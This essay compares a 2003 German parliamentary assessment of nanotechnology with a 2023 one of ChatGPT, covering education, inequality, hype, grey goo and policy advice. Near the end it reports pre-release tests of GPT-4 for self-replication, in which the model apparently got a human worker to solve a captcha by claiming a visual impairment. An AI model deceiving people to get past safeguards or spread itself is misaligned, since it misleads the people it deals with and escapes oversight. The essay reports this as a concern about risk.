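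In the 2023 scenario, someone builds or chooses a chatbot for mental health. The boy in the lawsuit had started using a general-purpose product for help with homework, and nobody had offered it to him as therapy.

### Learners, teachers and institutions

The debate about ChatGPT was especially intense in education and research, so Albrecht covers them in a separate chapter and organizes the part on education by the groups affected. Learners were already using ChatGPT in very different ways. One pupil asked it to explain material again in more detail, another used it for routine work to have more time for thinking, and a third copied its answers to English homework. Albrecht takes these accounts from a press report and calls them anecdotal.

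The fear was that pupils would stop learning to write, to search for information and to judge what they find. Albrecht doubts that this would happen on a large scale, because most learners are motivated and teachers can supervise work in class. The assumption about motivation seems optimistic for the third pupil, who said the method was handy "when you're lazy or have no time".

Teachers hoped ChatGPT would save them time in planning lessons and producing the same material at several levels of difficulty. Most participants in the debate wanted to work with it rather than ban it, though they were not necessarily typical of all teachers. Marking essays automatically was not yet feasible and raised legal problems, since examination rules generally require a human examiner.

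Examinations were the most urgent problem. Teachers use written work as evidence of what students know and how they think, and ChatGPT weakened that evidence. It had passed standardised examinations in medicine, law and computer science, although it failed the Bavarian school-leaving examination, and a bachelor's thesis written almost entirely with its help also failed. Programs for detecting AI-written text did not work reliably. A ban would be hard to enforce, and handwritten examinations put some students at a disadvantage. Albrecht therefore reports proposals that do not depend on detection, such as asking students to document how they worked or adding an oral examination.

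Schools and universities faced mainly legal difficulties. OpenAI required parental consent for users under 18, and it was unclear what the company did with the data users typed in. Some schools avoided these problems by using a teacher's account or a German intermediary that did not pass on personal data, but nobody had settled whether this was lawful.

In research, language models could summarise studies, help with programming and make it easier for scientists with weak English to publish. According to Albrecht, the rules of good scientific practice permit such help if authors disclose it. The journals *Nature* and *Science* refused to accept an AI system as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the results. Albrecht was more worried that training breaks the link between an idea and the text it came from, because researchers need that link to give credit and check claims.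 Faster writing could also produce more papers than anyone can review, and the resulting pressure would push more researchers to use the same tools.

### Who benefits

Both studies consider who would gain from the new technology, but they focus on different inequalities. Paschen and colleagues are mainly concerned with access. New medical treatments might benefit rich countries before poor ones, and within a country they might first benefit the wealthy, the well informed and people in cities. Paschen and colleagues thought nanotechnology was more likely to widen the gap between rich and poor countries than to narrow it, because only a few highly developed states had the necessary laboratories and skills. They acknowledge that many new technologies raise such questions.

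Fleischer and Grunwald call this possible gap the "nano-divide", after the "digital divide" in access to computers and the internet. They explicitly assume that unequal access to nanotechnology can matter much only if the technology brings large benefits, such as the promised treatments.

ChatGPT was free to use in 2023, so access was less of an obstacle, although Albrecht expected prices to rise. Inequality came more from differences in how well people could use it. Users have to know how to phrase a request and recognise a bad answer, and stronger pupils tend to gain more from new digital tools than weaker ones. As such tools spread, employers expect more of everyone, which leaves weaker pupils further behind. But ChatGPT could also reduce inequality by helping children who get no help with homework at home. A few informal early observations from schools suggested that it was increasing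 inequality.

Free access also had a downside for other people. Workers in Kenya had helped to train OpenAI's systems for low pay, and some of the material they handled was very distressing. Even a careful comparison of users would leave these workers out.

### What a focus on applications leaves out

Albrecht writes in the paper's summary that the balance of opportunities and risks can be judged only in concrete applications. Fleischer and Grunwald said much the same about nanotechnology in 2005.

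An invented fact may not matter in a short story, but it could be dangerous in advice about medicines. When the Bavarian public broadcaster tried GPT-3 for information boxes on climate change, checking the text took so long that its staff found it quicker to write the boxes themselves. Nobody could have predicted this from the model alone, because it depended on how accurate the boxes had to be.

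Several of the harms in the ChatGPT paper arise before anyone has chosen an application. The text that OpenAI used for training may include personal information. After training, it is hard to find out what a model has stored, or to correct or delete it, although researchers have extracted some training data. Training also raises a copyright question, however the model is later used. European law allows automated analysis of protected works under certain conditions, and in 2023 lawyers could not say whether training a language model met those conditions. Newspaper publishers said it did not.

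Bias also enters early, through the training text. To select this text for GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI used web pages recommended by users of the online forum Reddit, and researchers had found prejudices about gender, religion and ethnicity in some Reddit groups. Filters meant to remove offensive text can add to the bias by also removing text that reflects how marginalised groups speak. The effect depends on the application. A stereotype in a story may offend, whereas in a public office it could affect a decision about someone's benefits. But the best time for developers to correct the cause is before the model is applied.

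Disinformation is also hard to weigh, because the damage builds up across many uses of language models. The models make disinformation cheaper to produce and more convincing, and the experts whom Albrecht cites considered none of the proposed remedies sufficient. Even uses that are harmless on their own can add to the damage. Readers used to be able to judge a text partly by how well it was written, which no longer works when fluent text is so common. A newspaper, a marketing firm and a student might each have good reasons to use a chatbot and still, together, make people trust what they read less. Five separate scenarios cannot capture this combined effect.

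Albrecht covers all these problems, some of them in a separate chapter on law and sustainability, so the paper's assessment is better than one that only followed its rule. The rule works for a tool that someone selects for a particular job. With a general-purpose chatbot, the user decides the job and can change it mid-conversation, as the boy in the Californian lawsuit allegedly did. Toxicologists deal with a similar problem by testing a substance for its hazards and then studying how much of it people take in from each product. The equivalent for language models would be to test how a model responds to people in crisis even if its developer sells it only as an office assistant.

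## Distant visions, hype and the advice given to Parliament

Paschen and colleagues believed that much of the interested public had first heard of nanotechnology through far-reaching predictions, such as tiny robots that would cure diseases or destroy all life. They devoted a chapter to such visions, mainly studying their political effects rather than judging whether they would come true, since even a mistaken vision can attract money to a field or turn people against it.

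They call a vision short-term if it reaches at most 15 years ahead and long-term if it reaches further. A realistic vision builds on the science of its day, breaks no known law of nature and allows for changing circumstances. Only hindsight can show whether a vision was realistic, and many that once seemed so turned out to be utopian. Even a utopian vision can help if it starts a debate or draws people into research. It can also lead a government to waste money, or to hold back from supporting something useful.

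### Official promises and Drexler's assemblers

The chapter distinguishes the promises made in research policy from a more extreme futurism. The promises came mainly from people around the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US funding programme that President Clinton launched in January 2000. The White House spoke of fitting the contents of the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube, and of materials ten times stronger than steel. Clinton said that some of the goals might take 20 years or more. Scientists at an official workshop in 1999 had estimated that products made with the help of nanotechnology would be worth about a trillion dollars in 2015.

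A figure like that is nearly impossible to check. As Paschen and colleagues explain in their chapter on economics, nanotechnology usually improves one part of an existing product, but only the whole product has a price, so estimates tend to count the whole product. They also cite a study in which the bank Sal. Oppenheim warned of inflated expectations and predicted that nanotechnology would often enter industry and private life unnoticed by anyone but experts. The bank was largely right, since few people who buy a phone know that its chips contain structures a few nanometres wide.

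The futurism came from the American engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", machines that would build things atom by atom and could make almost anything the laws of nature allow. He expected them to bring abundance and perhaps an end to ageing, but also new ways to destroy the world. He founded the Foresight Institute to promote the idea, and well-known computer scientists such as Marvin Minsky supported it.

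Official visions could be just as extravagant. In December 2001 the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop on combining nanotechnology with biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Its organisers imagined direct communication between brains, world peace, and a humanity that would resemble a single brain by the end of the century. Paschen and colleagues warn readers not to let scepticism about Drexler lead them to overlook such promises. Coenen goes further in *Nanofuturismus*, a June 2004 article that looks back on the chapter, and says that the two sets of visions often cannot be cleanly separated by content. Both included hopes of global plenty, an end to pollution and much longer lives. The TAB report's division therefore shows who made a promise but is a poor guide to how plausible it was.

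One of the official visions, conversation with machines, has since come true. The report's table of long-term visions lists it as "artificial intelligence", a result of cheaper and more powerful computing. ChatGPT appeared 19 years later. The organisers of the 2001 workshop also expected that anyone, anywhere, would immediately get the information they needed in a form that suited them, which is roughly what people now hope for from a chatbot. But the same table also lists implants that give people radar vision and robots that build bases beyond the Earth, and it doesn't rate talking machines as more likely than these. Its time horizon was "15 years or longer", which set no deadline by which any entry could be proved wrong.

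### Grey goo

The most frightening vision was "grey goo", in which tiny robots escape control and could consume the whole living world. The robots would make copies of themselves from the material around them, so their number would grow explosively. Drexler had described the danger in 1986, but it became widely known through a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in the magazine *Wired*. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would make people superfluous or wipe them out, and he wanted researchers to stop developing these technologies. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, printed responses to the essay for months.

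Paschen and colleagues report several replies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that nanotechnology has no clear boundary, so nobody could say what a ban covered, and that a ban would only drive the work underground. He suggested building the robots so that someone could switch them all off from one place. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at the Foresight Institute, argued that artificial systems could not act autonomously in complex ways and would be far less adaptable than living organisms. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley dismissed grey goo as an impossible, childish fantasy. Other critics pointed out that a dangerous robot would need to move about in nature, recognise chemically complex surroundings and copy itself, and thought no robot could do all this for a very long time.

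Merkle and Smalley reached the same reassuring conclusion for different reasons. Merkle believed in Drexler's machines and was describing how he expected engineers to build them. That offers little protection against someone who builds them differently. If Smalley was right, nobody could build them. The TAB report gives Smalley's conclusion but not his reasoning, which he had published in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a tool for placing single atoms would be made of atoms too, so its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction takes place, and the atoms it was placing would stick to them. Drexler answered that his assemblers needed no such fingers, and that enzymes in living cells already build complicated molecules.

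Drexler and Smalley debated each other in *Chemical & Engineering News* in late 2003. According to Coenen, Smalley worried that many students apparently took the warnings seriously, and he portrayed Drexler as someone who frightened children.

### "Hope and hype" and the argument about priorities

Some US officials encouraged excitement on purpose. Phillip Bond, the under secretary of commerce for technology, told the workshop in December 2001 that he had tried to separate hype from hope but had come to doubt that the distinction mattered much in Washington. He said that the two together fed the public enthusiasm behind policy, and that "it gets budgets passed". In May 2002 he openly recommended a strategy of "hope and hype".

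Paschen and colleagues call this a tightrope walk. It could attract young scientists and keep politicians and companies interested, but it might also raise expectations so high that disappointment was inevitable. It could also spread fear, because optimists and pessimists shared the same picture of an all-powerful technology. People who believe that tiny machines will soon rebuild the human body can easily believe that such machines could also take it apart. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, whom Coenen quotes, similarly wrote that a field that uses visions to get funding "invites the company of visionaries".

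This raised the question of how technology assessment should deal with the frightening visions. Paschen and colleagues thought that examining them critically would help people discuss nanotechnology rationally, even if it made the visions more popular at first. But the work would use money and expertise that might be lacking for problems that seemed more urgent, such as the health effects of nanoparticles or the ethics of medical uses. They left this conflict unresolved in the chapter on visions, but they recommended both urgent research on nanoparticles and studies of whether Drexler's ideas were technically feasible.

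Limited attention was probably a stronger reason for caution than limited money. The German research ministry's nanotechnology budget could easily have covered a feasibility study, which needs a few chemists and physicists for some months, while research on nanoparticles needs toxicologists and laboratories for years. TAB's own report shows that attention was scarcer, with 22 pages on visions and only about five in the section on possible harm to health and the environment. The imbalance is partly excusable, since there was so little research on nanoparticles to report.

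Coenen also warned that the general public would be the main audience for a study of Drexler's visions, and that if the explanation was hard to follow, people might notice only that scientists were taking the visions seriously. Early evidence from Britain also made the rebuttal look less necessary. In 2003 Prince Charles had called for research into the possible dangers of nanotechnology, and newspapers had again taken up Joy's apocalyptic visions. Yet in a survey published in 2004, only 29% of respondents had heard of nanotechnology. The survey found that the public had only a vague idea of it and that the horror visions had barely influenced that idea. This is evidence against the belief that such visions had strongly shaped public opinion, although German opinion may have differed, and the interested readers TAB had in mind are a small part of the public. Coenen recommended regular surveys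 in Germany.

The argument about priorities also depends on the frightening vision being very unlikely. If self-replicating robots had been a serious prospect, they would have posed a greater danger than almost any nanoparticle. Paschen and colleagues were aware of this, and write in their section on military security that if scientists could not prove Drexler's and Joy's visions untenable, the state would have to take precautions, for example by banning the production of nanotechnology systems that can copy themselves in nature.

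That is a demanding standard. In November 2003 the US Congress passed a law on nanotechnology research. An earlier version had called for a study of whether Drexler's idea of "molecular manufacturing" was feasible, but the final text asked only about "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already knew to be possible. Coenen thought this made the study unnecessary. The National Research Council nevertheless considered Drexler's proposals in its 2006 review, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems might eventually achieve. By TAB's standard, failure to disprove the idea would have been a reason for a ban. A ban would have done little harm, since nobody knew how to build the machines. Drexler himself had already played down the danger, arguing in a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines.

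It would have been sensible to do a short feasibility study first and then give most of the money and attention to nanoparticles, which people were already inhaling. The report's recommendations come close to this but don't specify an order for the two tasks.

### Hype and distant risks in the ChatGPT paper

Albrecht's paper has no chapter on visions, but it covers inflated expectations in its introduction, where Albrecht aims to direct attention to questions that will matter "beyond the current hype". Albrecht draws on a 2011 TAB publication and research by the innovation scholar Harro van Lente and colleagues to explain that hype brings a technology attention and starts public debate, but that the expectations are often exaggerated and disappointment follows. The example is voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which had recently fallen short of expectations. Hype can also distract people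 from the conditions under which companies develop a technology, or from other technologies that would be more effective in the long run.

For the point about distraction, Albrecht cites the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, who coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a promoter's exaggerated claims and merely turns them into warnings. The term fits Joy's essay well, since he largely accepted Drexler's and Kurzweil's predictions. TAB thus raised a similar concern in both studies, though in 2003 it analysed the visions at length and in 2023 it mostly set them aside to concentrate on uses that were already foreseeable.

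Earlier hypes turned out to be a weak guide to the hype around ChatGPT. ChatGPT did not follow Alexa's course, and by October 2025 it had about 800 million weekly users. That figure does not show that every expectation was justified, and Albrecht did not predict a collapse.

Albrecht gives catastrophic risk little space in the paper. In the summary, Albrecht lists the concrete risks under discussion as a flood of computer-generated text, spam, attacks on computer security, disinformation and growing inequality, but doesn't include people losing control of AI. A footnote covers the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, along with its critics. The letter gets so little space partly because it came out at the end of March 2023, after Albrecht had largely stopped taking in new information.

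The old fear of self-replication reappears in another footnote. Albrecht reports that before GPT-4's release, testers examined whether it could use the internet on its own to copy itself and manipulate people into helping it past captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. According to OpenAI, the model could not replicate itself effectively in preliminary tests, but it did get a human worker to solve a captcha after pretending to have a visual impairment.

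In 2003 the debate about self-replication was entirely theoretical, because there was no robot to examine. Twenty years later a company could test an existing product for this ability, and part of the result was disturbing. That deserved more than a footnote, even in a paper written in two months. Leading nanotechnology scientists had also mocked the fear of grey goo, whereas in May 2023, five weeks after the date of the paper, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many of the other signatories were academics with nothing to sell, which is a reason not to dismiss the statement as criti-hype, although warnings about a product's power can also advertise it.

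### Recommendations in 2003, questions in 2023

The nanotechnology report ends with 15 pages on the need for action, addressed mainly to the state. Paschen and colleagues wanted nanotechnology to remain a priority for public research funding, with more weight on practical benefits. They also wanted a central source of information for the public, and international cooperation to keep nanotechnology out of chemical and biological weapons.

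Paschen and colleagues called most urgently for research on health and the environment. As far as they knew, Germany had no programme to study the effects of nanotechnology systematically, while new products were arriving relatively quickly. Researchers did not know how nanoparticles spread, how many were already in the environment, how to handle them safely or what would change when factories made them in larger quantities. Paschen and colleagues asked for toxicity tests, models of how particles pass into blood and tissue, and methods for judging the danger in workplaces. They wanted this research partly because uncertainty about safety could keep products off the market.

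The 2003 assessment also recommended a review of existing law, since Germany had no rules specifically for nanotechnology. The review would start with seven sets of rules, on subjects such as chemicals, medicines, food and safety at work. One question concerned the limits on fine dust, which are set by weight, although the harm nanoparticles do to the airways depends more on their volume and surface area. Many very small particles can have a very large surface area but weigh almost nothing, so air could meet the limit and still be harmful. An EU directive of 2024 requires authorities to monitor ultrafine particles at certain sites but still sets no limit for their number.

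The proposed monitoring programme was meant to keep such questions under review after the study ended. Its staff would regularly collect signs of medical, environmental, social and economic effects, suggest research where knowledge was missing, follow public opinion and point out when the law needed changing.

Much of this advice was to find things out, so it partly resembled the ChatGPT paper's questions. But Paschen and colleagues named laws to review and research to fund, and a ministry could start on either immediately. Albrecht closes with four pages of further questions on regulation, the technical development of the models, the exchange of knowledge and participation of those affected, and research policy. He leaves others to decide what to do about them.

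Albrecht takes a position on some points, writing in the summary that regulation should limit unwanted developments without hindering innovation, and that international measures such as the EU's planned AI Act seem especially suitable. The act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

Albrecht reports a demand that developers publish a profile of each model's important characteristics. OpenAI had published only parts of such a profile for GPT-4. But openness also carried risks. Soon after Meta gave researchers access to its model LLaMA on request, unknown people put it on the internet, where anyone could adapt it for any purpose. For research policy, the main concern was dependence on a few American companies. Albrecht mentions LEAM, an initiative to build large AI models in Europe, but does not say whether the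 state should pay for it. By contrast, TAB told Parliament in 2003 that nanotechnology funding should remain a priority.

The restraint was honest, given how little anyone knew in April 2023. But members of parliament have to decide on laws and budgets even when the evidence is incomplete, and a list of questions helps them less than a set of options with the arguments for each.

### What Parliament did with the studies

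The Bundestag debated the nanotechnology report and motions on the subject from all the parliamentary groups on 6 May 2004, about ten months after the date on the report's cover. The governing Social Democrats and Greens had tabled theirs the day before. They borrowed several of TAB's proposals, including the central source of information, and called for guiding principles for a sustainable and socially acceptable nanotechnology.

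In their motion, they followed TAB almost word for word on visions. They wrote that critical discussion of futuristic visions of salvation and horror should be an important part of public information, because these visions had strongly shaped the public debate so far. Paschen and colleagues had made the same claim about the debate, but had also recommended a study of how far the visions really influenced public opinion. The passage Coenen quotes from the motion repeats the claim without any such doubt. Members of the opposition were also worried, and said in the debate that horror visions could endanger the development of nanotechnology.

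The government had already begun to inform the public. In January 2004 the research ministry sent an exhibition vehicle, the "nanoTruck", on a tour of Germany. According to Coenen, the accompanying brochure briefly discussed Drexler's ideas, Smalley's criticism and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about dangerous nanorobots.

The ChatGPT paper reached members of parliament much faster. The committee that requested it discussed the subject in a public session on 26 April 2023, less than three months after the request. The speed mattered because schools and public offices already had to decide how to deal with ChatGPT.

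In November 2025, TAB issued rules for using generative AI in its own work. It has particular reason to be careful with these tools, because its studies depend heavily on literature that members of parliament rarely have time to check. Albrecht had warned in 2023 that ChatGPT invents plausible references.
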